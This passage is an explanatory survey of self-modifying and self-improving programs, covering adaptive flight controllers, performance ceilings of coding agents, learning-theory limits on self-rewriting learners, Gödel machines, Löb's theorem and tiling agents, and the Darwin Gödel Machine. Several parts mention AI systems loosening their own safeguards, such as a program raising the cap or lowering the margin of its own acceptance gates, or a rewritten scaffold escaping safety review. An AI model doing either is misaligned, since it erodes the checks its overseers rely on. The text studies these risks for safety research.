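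They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It started from an ordinary controller tuned for ten points along the planned flight, and adaptation only added corrections to it. When a control surface hit the end of its travel, the controller worked out how much of the error this accounted for and did not learn from that part. It also limited how far the adapted parameters $\theta$ could go:

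$$\dot\theta = -(\text{correction for the error}) - \theta\left(1 - \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\theta_{\max}}\right)^2 f(\theta),$$

where $f(\theta)$ is 0 as long as the parameters are inside the limit and 1 once they reach it. Inside the limit, the last term does nothing. Outside, it pulls the parameters back, and it pulls harder the further they have gone.

With the same simulated failure, this controller completed the flight. The result supports the claim that limits built into the update rule can keep a self-adjusting system under control in a situation where the MH-96 lost control. It does not justify Dydek and colleagues' broader conclusion that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. They simulated one planned flight and one kind of failure, which they had designed the controller to handle.

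By the early 1980s there were proofs that certain adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer's equations had the right form. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then showed that if the equations left out a small, fast effect, such as a lag in an actuator, an ordinary disturbance could make the gain drift upwards until the system became unstable. Control engineers responded by restricting the adaptation. They bounded the parameters, continually nudged them towards safe values, or stopped the controller from learning from errors too small to be meaningful.

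Both remedies can be tried on the program with the runaway step size. If it leaves the step size alone whenever the error is below 0.001, the step size stays at 1.04 after round five and the program converges. But this depends partly on the starting error. If the error starts at 1,000, it never gets below 0.02 before the step size passes 2, so the program never stops adapting and the error still grows without bound. A cap of 1.9 on the step size works in both cases, provided that $\lambda$ stays below about 1.05. The designer has to know this limit on $\lambda$ beforehand to choose the cap, just as Dydek and colleagues had to choose $\theta_{\max}$.

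A program can also change its rules less often. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described systems with a fast inner loop that handles ordinary disturbances and a slow outer loop that rewrites the inner one only after it has repeatedly failed. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement for AI agents. Under Ashby's scheme, the program in the table would have kept its step size of 0.5, which was working, and its error would have halved every round indefinitely. It would have reached a small error more slowly, but it would have stayed there. The recommendation rests on an analogy, and in an agent it is much harder to tell an ordinary disturbance from a repeated failure.

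### Why the gains run out

A program that keeps its best version so far, and returns to it when a revision fails, is less likely to diverge by its own measure, but it may run out of improvements. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) analyses when this happens to coding agents that revise their own work.

Suppose that a score $V$ between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a draft, and that round $t$ of revision raises the expected score by at least $g_t$. The total cannot exceed the room there was at the start:

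$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} g_t \le 1 - V(z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the first draft. An agent that starts at 0.6 has 0.4 left to gain, so it can gain 0.01 or more in at most 40 rounds, and the guaranteed gains must eventually shrink towards zero. They need not take the agent to the top. Gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, which leaves the agent stalled just short of 0.8.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that this is easy to prove. They want to draw attention to the reachable set, meaning all the edits an agent can arrive at with its present model and scaffold. If the best result in that set scores 0.8, the agent will level off at or below 0.8 however long it runs. To get past 0.8, it needs a larger set. Growth of the set is necessary but not sufficient for runaway improvement, because each addition can help less than the one before. A score capped at 1 rules out endless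 gains in any case, so a runaway would need a measure of quality with no maximum. They regard the assumption that such a measure exists as the hardest part of the problem.

The main practical claim by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues is that an agent whose model is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, may still gain abilities if it can rewrite its scaffold. For example, it might write a script that runs tests in isolation and use it in every later round to check patches it could not check before. Its reachable set would then have grown, although the model is the same. The researchers assume that the weights set some final ceiling, but the agent's abilities could still jump before reaching it. They point out that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after events in training, so a rewritten scaffold could go unexamined for some time.

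Adding more agents does not raise the ceiling if one picks the best answer, because that answer can be no better than what the best agent can reach. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In one test of 30 agents built on two models from the same company, every round had at least one task that all 30 failed, and a majority vote would have failed on 23 of 55 tasks.

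One piece of evidence that agents level off is an experiment on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with tests. Agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 faults, and six set-ups each tried every fault five times, for 1,650 runs in total. From each round to the next, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.097, then 0.036, then 0.033 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029 with the stronger Claude Sonnet. At most 2.9 percent of rounds made the code worse, so the later rounds were mostly wasted rather than harmful.

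This is the predicted shape, but it could have arisen without any ceiling. The agent stopped as soon as it had solved a task, so solved tasks contributed gains of zero, and the remaining tasks were harder on average. The scoring was also unreliable at first. When the researchers checked the first version of the scorer they had written, using patches known to be correct, 23 of 50 tasks failed because of faults in the scorer.

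The other evidence is a record of 401 sessions in which programmers at a company worked with AI assistance. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell from one change to the next. But the researchers found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, when people wrote all the code. The decline was somewhat slower in those sessions, where each change averaged about 0.86 of the size of the last, compared with about 0.77 in the AI sessions. People generally make big changes first and polish afterwards, which can explain both records without a fixed reachable set.

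Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit all this and describe an experiment that could settle it, which they did not run. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools at all
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search the code as well
- the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

Each version would attempt the same tasks and run every round, even after a success. If the hypothesis is right, the share of tasks that the agent can solve given many attempts should level off under each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher level when a new tool lets it solve more tasks. That level could rise during a run only under the last scaffold. If the share were the same under all four, these scaffolds would not be expanding the set of tasks the agent can solve, and testing the model alone would be enough. Nobody has run this experiment, so we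 know that current coding agents level off in these settings, but not why.

### How much can a program change and still learn?

A growing reachable set lets a program escape a ceiling but also makes its successes less trustworthy, because a program that can try enough different rules will find one that fits its past data by chance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this prevents learning. Their result depends on two standard ideas from learning theory.

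The first is PAC learnability, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Take a family of possible rules for sorting mail. A rule's risk, $R$, is the share of new letters it would get wrong. The family is PAC learnable if some learning procedure, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the family:

$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) + \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta.$$

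Here $\hat h$ is the rule the procedure picks, $\mathcal{H}$ is the family, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The number of examples may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the same number must be enough whatever kind of mail the owner gets. This last requirement, which is very demanding, makes the guarantee "distribution-free".

VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a family of rules. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a sorter might give each letter a score and junk everything above some threshold. It can label any single letter either way by moving the threshold. But with two letters it can never junk the one with the lower score and keep the other, so the family of threshold rules has VC dimension 1. If a family has infinite VC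 dimension, there are sets of examples of every size that it can label in every possible way, so a perfect fit to past examples gives no general guarantee about future ones.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. The program can switch to a different method of fitting the polynomial, which changes only how it searches. It can also raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its score, and a higher degree lets it represent more classifiers. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d+1$ coefficients, and the VC dimension of the family is also $d+1$. At degree 9 the program can therefore match any labels on ten points. If those labels are random, it will do no better than chance on the next point.

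Their theorem states that distribution-free PAC learnability survives self-modification if and only if the reachable set has finite VC dimension. The reachable set contains every rule in every version the program could reach under its own policy for changing itself. Limiting each version separately is not enough. If every version contained exactly one fixed rule, each would have a VC dimension of zero, but if the program could move through an unlimited variety of such rules, the reachable set could match any labels at all.

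The proof applies classical results to this new set. These results give the number of examples that is enough if the set's VC dimension is finite, and show that no number is enough if it is infinite.

A program that stores $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ possible states, so if its state determines its answers, its reachable set has a VC dimension of at most $n$. The reachable set therefore has finite capacity on any machine with fixed storage. But a gigabyte of rewritable storage allows a VC dimension of up to 8 billion, and no mail sorter will ever have that many examples. It is more useful to compare the size of the reachable set with the amount of data. If the set is too large for the data, the program loses the guarantee that it will learn, but it may still learn. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

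A program also might not run away like this. If it is scored only on how well it fits its stored examples, raising the degree doesn't improve its score once it fits them all, although new examples could start the growth again. Wang and colleagues have to assume that the score includes a bonus for capacity itself to prove that a program's capacity grows without end. Their theorem shows what happens if capacity grows without limit, but not how often it would.

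Changes to the update rule alone can cause trouble even when the family of rules stays the same. For programs that learn by many small corrections, Wang and colleagues bound the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the $m$ training examples:

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{2LG}{m}\,M e^{\beta M}.$$

$M$ is the sum of the program's step sizes, and $L$, $G$ and $\beta$ describe how steep and how curved its error measure is. With $\beta = 1$, raising $M$ from 1 to 5 increases the bound about 270-fold, so a program could set a limit on $M$. However, the proof requires a schedule of step sizes that doesn't depend on individual training examples. The program in the table chose each step size based on its latest error, so the guarantee generally wouldn't cover that program if it learned from training examples in the same way.

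### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose two tests, or gates, that every rewrite must pass before the program adopts it. The new version must make clearly fewer mistakes than the old one on a separate validation set, and all its possible rules must belong to a family fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most $K$. They let $K$ depend on the amount of training data.

In symbols, the validation gate requires

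$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau),$$

where $\hat R_V$ is the share of mistakes on the validation set, $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which that share is likely to differ from the true risk for any rule in the family, and $\tau$ is the real improvement one insists on. Suppose that $\varepsilon_V$ is 2 percentage points, $\tau$ is 1 point, and the old version gets 20 percent of the validation set wrong. The new version must then get no more than 15 percent wrong. In the worst case the old version's true risk is only 18 percent and the new one's is as high as 17 percent, so the new version is still better by the required point.

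The rule also makes the program settle. The true risk falls by at least $\tau$ with every accepted rewrite, so if it starts at 20 percent and the best rule in the family has a risk of 5 percent, there can be at most 15 rewrites. The program may well stop earlier, at a higher risk, because many real improvements are too small to be accepted.

The price is a large amount of data. The margin $\varepsilon_V$ shrinks roughly as

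$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}},$$

where $n_V$ is the size of the validation set and $\delta_V$ the accepted chance that the margin fails. Leaving out a constant factor, a VC dimension of only 10 and 95 percent confidence already call for about 32,000 validation examples to get the 2-point margin. On the other hand, the program can use the same validation set again and again, as long as the family, the cap and the margins were all fixed before anyone looked at it. If it adjusts any of them in the light of the results, it needs fresh examples or a more careful method. The cap also has to hold for everything the agent can change at once. Nobody has a good general way to compute such a cap for an agent that can rewrite its notes, tools and prompts together, and Wang and colleagues call this the main practical problem.

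### When the record is not a fair sample

All these guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. An agent's record of its own interactions rarely meets this condition, because the agent's actions influence what it sees, one entry often leads to the next, and the world changes in the meantime.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 letters, the mail sorter's old version wrongly junks 10 and lets 50 pieces of junk through, while a new version wrongly junks 80 and lets 10 through. The new version makes 90 mistakes instead of 60. But the owner corrects every piece of junk in the inbox and notices only one in ten mistakes in the junk folder, so the record shows 51 mistakes for the old version and 18 for the new one. At the validation gate, the new version therefore appears 3.3 percentage points better, and the program may adopt it even though it loses eight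 times as many of the owner's letters.

More letters would not help, because the owner would overlook the same share of them. The assumption that the validation score lies within $\varepsilon_V$ of the true risk has failed. Without it, the program can pass the gate every time and still get steadily worse. The cap on capacity may still hold, but it no longer guarantees anything about the program's results.

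Statisticians can repair some of this. The sorter could send the inbox a random one in 20 of the letters it would have junked, and count each mistake it finds among them 20 times. The owner would see a little more junk, but the sorter would get a fair estimate of its own mistakes. This is a simple form of importance weighting, one of several methods that Wang and colleagues say would be needed when their assumptions don't hold. It does not help when the mail changes. If forgers start imitating the owner's bank next month, reweighting this month's letters will not reveal it, so any guarantee would need an assumption about how fast the mail can change. Agents that accumulate their own notes and memories face this problem in practice, and noisy test results add another.

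The two-gate rule also works only if the program cannot loosen the gates. A program that gains from every accepted rewrite would also gain from raising the cap or lowering the margin. Samuel and Lenat both ended up preventing their programs from changing the critical part. Wang and colleagues accept either that solution or outside enforcement. They would also let the program change its gates if each change came with a certificate that the reachable set stays within bounds. The procedure that checks the certificates would then need protection too, and they do not claim to have solved that regress.

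## Can a program prove that a rewrite is safe before making it?

The strictest requirement for a rewrite is a mathematical proof that it will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may change any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the change will raise its expected success. Schmidhuber named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

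### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs two routines side by side. The solver does the useful work, such as sorting mail, and may do it poorly at first. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

The proofs start from axioms that the designer puts into the first version of the software. They describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
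- the initial software itself, bit by bit
- what the designer knows or assumes about the environment
- the reward that each input brings and the cost of each computation
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function, which expresses the overall goal as a number

A program can contain a complete description of itself, though this may seem circular. It can be written to print its own code, and it can use the same method to supply that code to a proof.

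A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step. $E_\mu$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probability distribution $\mu$. For example, a mail sorter might get 1 point for each letter it puts in the right folder and lose a little for each second of computing, so a long, fruitless search for proofs would lower its score.

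The searcher works by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it has just read in the machine's memory. It therefore cannot slip an invalid step into a proof. It also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has the form

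$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit = 0),\, Env(t_1)].$$

This means that at time $t_1$ the machine's expected utility is higher if it runs *switchprog* than if it leaves its software unchanged. If $t_1$ has not passed, the machine changes *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits for $t_1$ and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms.

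### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". The proof relies on the fact that the searcher keeps running if the machine leaves its software alone. Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite that would sort one more letter in a hundred correctly, and in another hour it would find one that would sort five more. If adopting the small improvement now would prevent the machine from making the large one, waiting has the higher utility, so the inequality is false and a searcher with true axioms can't prove it. The machine never has to list the alternatives, because the value of waiting already includes them. The value of switching likewise includes every later rewrite that the new software would make, so the proof also covers the recursion.

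The theorem shows that switching is "optimal" only in the sense that it is better than waiting for this particular searcher to find something else. The new program may still be far from the best possible.

The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak an assumption because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the designer of a mail sorter adds the axiom that the owner corrects every misfiled letter. This is consistent with the other axioms but false, because owners seldom look in the junk folder. The machine could then validly prove that it should junk far more letters. Schmidhuber lets the axioms express uncertainty about the environment as probabilities, but the designer has to get those right too.

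The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a proof exists. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either, but people often change their methods on good evidence without a proof. His better reply is that many useful changes have easy proofs. The machine might show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the effort, whatever the exact utilities are. In another of his examples, it is eight in the evening, the fridge is empty and the shops close at half past. An agent can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

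Even when a proof exists, the program may take too long to find it. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time according to its prior probability, which falls with its length. Schmidhuber shows that this is as fast as any single technique, up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. A technique of 12 instructions, each drawn from ten possible ones, might have a probability of one in a trillion. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher may take up to 26 days to find the proof at a billion steps a second. With three more instructions, it may take more than 70 years. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it must first find a proof that doing so is worthwhile.

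The design does better at preserving its goal. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores higher under the current one, so it cannot switch to a function that gives every outcome the maximum score. A program that judged each future by the function it would have at that point would favor that switch. But the safeguard also preserves the designer's mistakes.

Schmidhuber points out that the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, if repeating one simple action forever brings the greatest reward. He also describes a version that accepts any rewrite provably no worse than its present software. If switching carried no penalty, this version could alternate endlessly between two equally good programs.

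### Löb's theorem

The value of a rewrite that affects the searcher depends on what the new searcher will go on to prove and whether those proofs are reliable. The machine could try to justify such a rewrite by arguing that its successor will prove each change good before making it, and that the changes will therefore be good, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this argument.

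Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ has a proof of $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $T \vdash$ means that $T$ proves what follows. In words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$ itself.

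The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and reason within $T$:

1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves that it does so, because it can check the proof.
2. From $\psi$ and the fact that $\psi$ is provable, $T$ gets a proof of $\varphi$.
3. By the assumption, $\varphi$ is then true.
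4. So if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$. This is exactly what $\psi$ says, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
5. By steps 1 to 3, $T$ therefore proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the theorem yields Gödel's famous result that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Now take an agent, A, that handles its owner's mail and never acts until it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to B, a faster agent that applies the same test in the same system. By reading B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action $b$, then $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. But A needs to know that $b$ *is* safe. The missing step is

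$$\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b),$$

and A needs it for every action that B might take. One of these is deleting the whole inbox. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove the missing step for this action only if it also proves that deleting the inbox is safe. If $T$ is any good, it doesn't. A therefore cannot approve B in this way, even though B is exactly as careful as A.

If A instead examined every action B might take and proved each one safe, B would be limited to actions A had already worked out, which defeats the purpose of building something cleverer. In a 2015 review of the problem, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They started from the premise that an agent has to reason about such a successor in general terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions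 in detail would already be as smart.

A can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and build stronger systems by

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \text{“whatever } T_k \text{ proves is true”}.$$

An agent that uses $T_3$ can trust a successor that uses $T_2$, which can trust one that uses $T_1$, which can trust one that uses $T_0$, where the chain ends. Starting from $T_{100}$ would give a hundred generations, but each could prove less than its parent, which is a drawback for a program meant to improve itself.

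This doesn't refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites whose value the machine has proved, but it probably rules out many of the most interesting rewrites. Rewrites that only make a routine faster are easier to verify, because the agent can prove that the old and new routines give the same answers without proving that those answers are right.

### Agents that approve their own copies

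*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that held workshops on the problem. An agent "tiles" if it will approve a successor with nearly the same design and similar goals, which will approve another in turn, like tiles repeated across a floor. To trust later agents in this setting, an agent must be able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true (*Tiling Agents*, online reference entry).

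Simply granting an agent this trust is dangerous. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button eventually, and it can press the button today or leave it to tomorrow's copy. The copy will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, so today's agent concludes that it can safely wait. The copy reasons the same way the next day, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discussed this "procrastination paradox" alongside the Löbian obstacle. A good solution has to let an agent trust its copies enough to approve them, but not so much that each one leaves the task to the next.

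One proposal, which owes much to Fallenstein, is parametric polymorphism. It adds to the formal system a symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number that the system does not specify, along with axioms of the form

$$\kappa > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \Box\varphi(\kappa) \;\to\; \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

In words, whatever the system proves about $\kappa$ holds for the next number down. This is slightly weaker than full self-trust, and the difference keeps the system consistent. If $\kappa$ is 0, the new axioms have no content and do no harm. If the system is right when $\kappa$ is 5, the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is 6, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number.

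The mail agent can use this to approve its successor. Each agent now acts only if it can prove that nobody will delete a letter without permission in the next $\kappa$ steps. Agent A can use the fact that B will have such a proof tomorrow to prove that the inbox will be safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps from then. If today's step is also safe, the inbox is safe for $\kappa$ steps from today, which is what A had to prove. B can approve its own successor by the same argument and with the same axioms, so the axioms no longer have to get weaker from one agent to the next. Since what the system proves is true for every value of $\kappa$, the inbox stays safe indefinitely.

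This works for goals of the form "this must never happen", but it is less helpful with the button. If $\kappa$ is 0, A has no grounds for relying on tomorrow's copy, so it must press the button itself. This removes the paradox, but it also means A can no longer leave a job to a successor on trust alone.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented their results as a partial answer and called their extension to probabilities and expected utility very crude. Their agents mostly operate in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself, which is the case that matters in practice.

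### Trust in degrees

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer and a theorem prover supplies new results. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

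Ordinary probability theory already includes a mild kind of self-trust. Someone who expects that tomorrow's evidence will move their estimate to 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, should hold an estimate of 0.6 today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes a similar condition for a reasoner whose beliefs change because it has learned more logical facts. In rough form, the self-trust theorem is

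$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $P_n$ is the reasoner's probability at time $n$, $f(n)$ is a later time, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as $n$ grows". If the reasoner supposes that it will one day consider a statement more than 95 percent likely, it considers the statement at least 95 percent likely on that supposition, even if it now finds it implausible.

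Self-reference can still cause problems, as with a sentence that amounts to "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If that future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the reasoner should not defer to its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the reasoner refer to its future beliefs only with limited precision. The reasoner assigns the sentence a very low probability if told that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, but assigns it about 0.5 if told that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

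This result shows that a reasoner can partly trust its own future conclusions without running into Löb's theorem, but it doesn't solve the successor problem. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no limit on early mistakes, and it covers only a future self that runs the same algorithm. That algorithm is also far too slow to use. Finally, the result concerns beliefs, whereas an agent considering a rewrite must choose an action.

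*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a more recent paper on the choice of actions, builds on a 2025 result about when an agent sees no advantage in modifying itself. That result assumes that the agent knows exactly which future choices will be best. The newer analysis allows an error of $\varepsilon$ and finds that the error does not grow through the argument. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choices by at most 0.02, no self-modification can look better than staying as it is by more than 0.02. The analysis does not establish that the error ever becomes small enough, which would require it to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the situations that self-modification could bring about.

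### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was trying to build a Gödel machine when he gave the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). His groundwork was Sleight, a programming system in which running code can read and change its own source code, its variables and its list of unfinished calls. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

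Sleight normally stops a process before reading it, because reading a running program can change it. Schmidhuber had anticipated this problem. In his design, a query about the memory at step 7,770,000 might return a theorem about step 7,775,555, because the reading takes time, and it returns nothing if the reading itself would alter the answer. A process in Sleight can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it. EURISKO lacked this protection when it overwrote parts of its own LISP environment.

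By 2013, Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved. He was still working out how to describe Sleight's own rules of operation inside a program that Sleight runs, which was necessary before the machine could prove anything about itself. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are generally designed to reason about systems that do not change, and here the changing system would include the prover itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent, is named after the Gödel machine but evaluates its rewrites with tests rather than proofs.

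Even then, Steunebrink doubted that anyone could start such a machine and leave it alone. He thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat as they raise children, spending a lot of time with them, testing them occasionally and correcting them where necessary. He was working on both approaches in case one failed.

### Growing a program instead

Three years later, Steunebrink argued for the second approach with Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), they object that proofs about a system in the real world rest on assumptions that will always be incomplete, so the proofs are worthless as a guide to what the system will do there. They also cite Löb's theorem and the amount of computation needed to search for proofs. They complain that most researchers start with a candidate rewrite and ask whether it is safe, but say little about where good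 candidates come from.

Their alternative, experience-based AI (EXPAI), stores everything the system knows in very small pieces called granules. A granule can predict what will happen next and work backwards from a goal to an action. In a mail sorter, a new granule might predict that the owner will junk invoices from unknown senders. It starts with very low confidence, so at first it only makes predictions. The system lets it help choose actions if its predictions keep coming true, and deletes it if they fail, usually before it has affected any letter. The system also merges reliable granules into more general ones, partly to avoid forgetting what it has learned.

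Schmidhuber had used a related idea in the 1990s in his success-story algorithm, which periodically reviewed a program's changes to itself and undid those that had not been followed by a lasting rise in its rate of reward. He later considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method could only measure how useful a change had been so far.

EXPAI limits what the system can rewrite. A fixed controller chooses actions by combining granules with goals, and Steunebrink's slides for MIRI describe this controller as shielded from self-modification. The system also cannot change the routines that generate its subgoals. People can revise its goals and constraints at any time. This addresses a weakness of the Gödel machine, which would consistently pursue a badly written utility function.

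People would also teach and test the system as it grows. Some tests should pressure the system with a task that it can barely complete without breaking a constraint, starting where failure would do little harm. Tests should also check for understanding as well as correct answers. Asked whether an upside-down table is a table, a system that understands tables might say that it would be one if somebody turned it over, rather than just answer yes or no. A trustworthy system should report falling confidence before it fails. Steunebrink and colleagues want much of this to happen early, before the system becomes powerful or capable of deception.

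The case for EXPAI is weaker than its criticism of proofs. A prototype, AERA, learned to take part in real-time dialogue by observing people, which shows that granules can support a difficult skill but not that thousands of small changes stay safe together. The argument that they stay safe depends on a world that is regular and not too deceptive, and on a teacher being available early on. A sorter whose owner overlooks most of its mistakes would raise its confidence in bad granules as readily as in good ones. The system can also delete a granule, but it can't undo what the granule has already done, such as deleting a letter.

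Proof can still be useful despite these objections. A proof that no granule can alter the controller would not depend on the world outside the computer, though it would still assume that the hardware works as described. Steunebrink and colleagues accept that parts of an EXPAI system could be formally verified. Using proofs for the small fixed part and experience for everything that depends on the world seems more promising than relying on either method alone.

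*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a compromise that uses statistical certificates instead of proofs. The agent's base model stays frozen, and the agent can change only the software around the model and a small add-on that steers it. Each change has to pass a statistical test that remains valid no matter when one checks the results, and all the tests share a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5 percent, a designer could allow a 1 percent risk of wrongly accepting each of five changes, leaving nothing for a sixth. The certificates avoid Löb's theorem because they don't certify that everything a successor proves is true. But such tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

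## Can testing each rewrite take the place of proof?

A program that cannot prove a rewrite useful can still try it out. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, an extra tool may help a coding agent in one set-up but confuse it in another. Their system, also called the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's design requires with results on coding tests.

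### A family tree of coding agents

The machine begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agent's language model stays frozen, so the agent can change only the code around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
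3. The parent programs this improvement into a copy of itself, the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to further tasks.

A child does not have to beat its parent to join the archive. Scores matter when the machine picks the next parent, which it does at random with weights

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

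where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solved 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the machine is nearly three times as likely to pick it. A childless agent at 20 percent still gets about 0.05.

Writing a child agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving agents. The claim that the process is recursive depends on this assumption. The agents cannot rewrite the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension in which agents can also edit the procedure that proposes and applies changes.

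Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 80 rounds on each of two collections of problems, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software faults, with the tasks that people judged unsolvable removed. Polyglot consists mostly of shorter exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the first agent solved 20 percent of the tasks and the best one solved 50 percent. Among open-source agents designed by people whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced by April 2025, the best solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The machine's agents improved through sensible engineering, such as editing a few lines without overwriting the whole file, making several attempts at a task, and having a language model choose among the results.

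The researchers then took parts of the machine away:

| Version of the machine | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent programs every child | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Even in the complete version, only 51 percent of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, so nearly half of the rewrites removed an ability the parent had. The archive does not prevent these failures, but it lets the machine recover from them by returning to any earlier agent.

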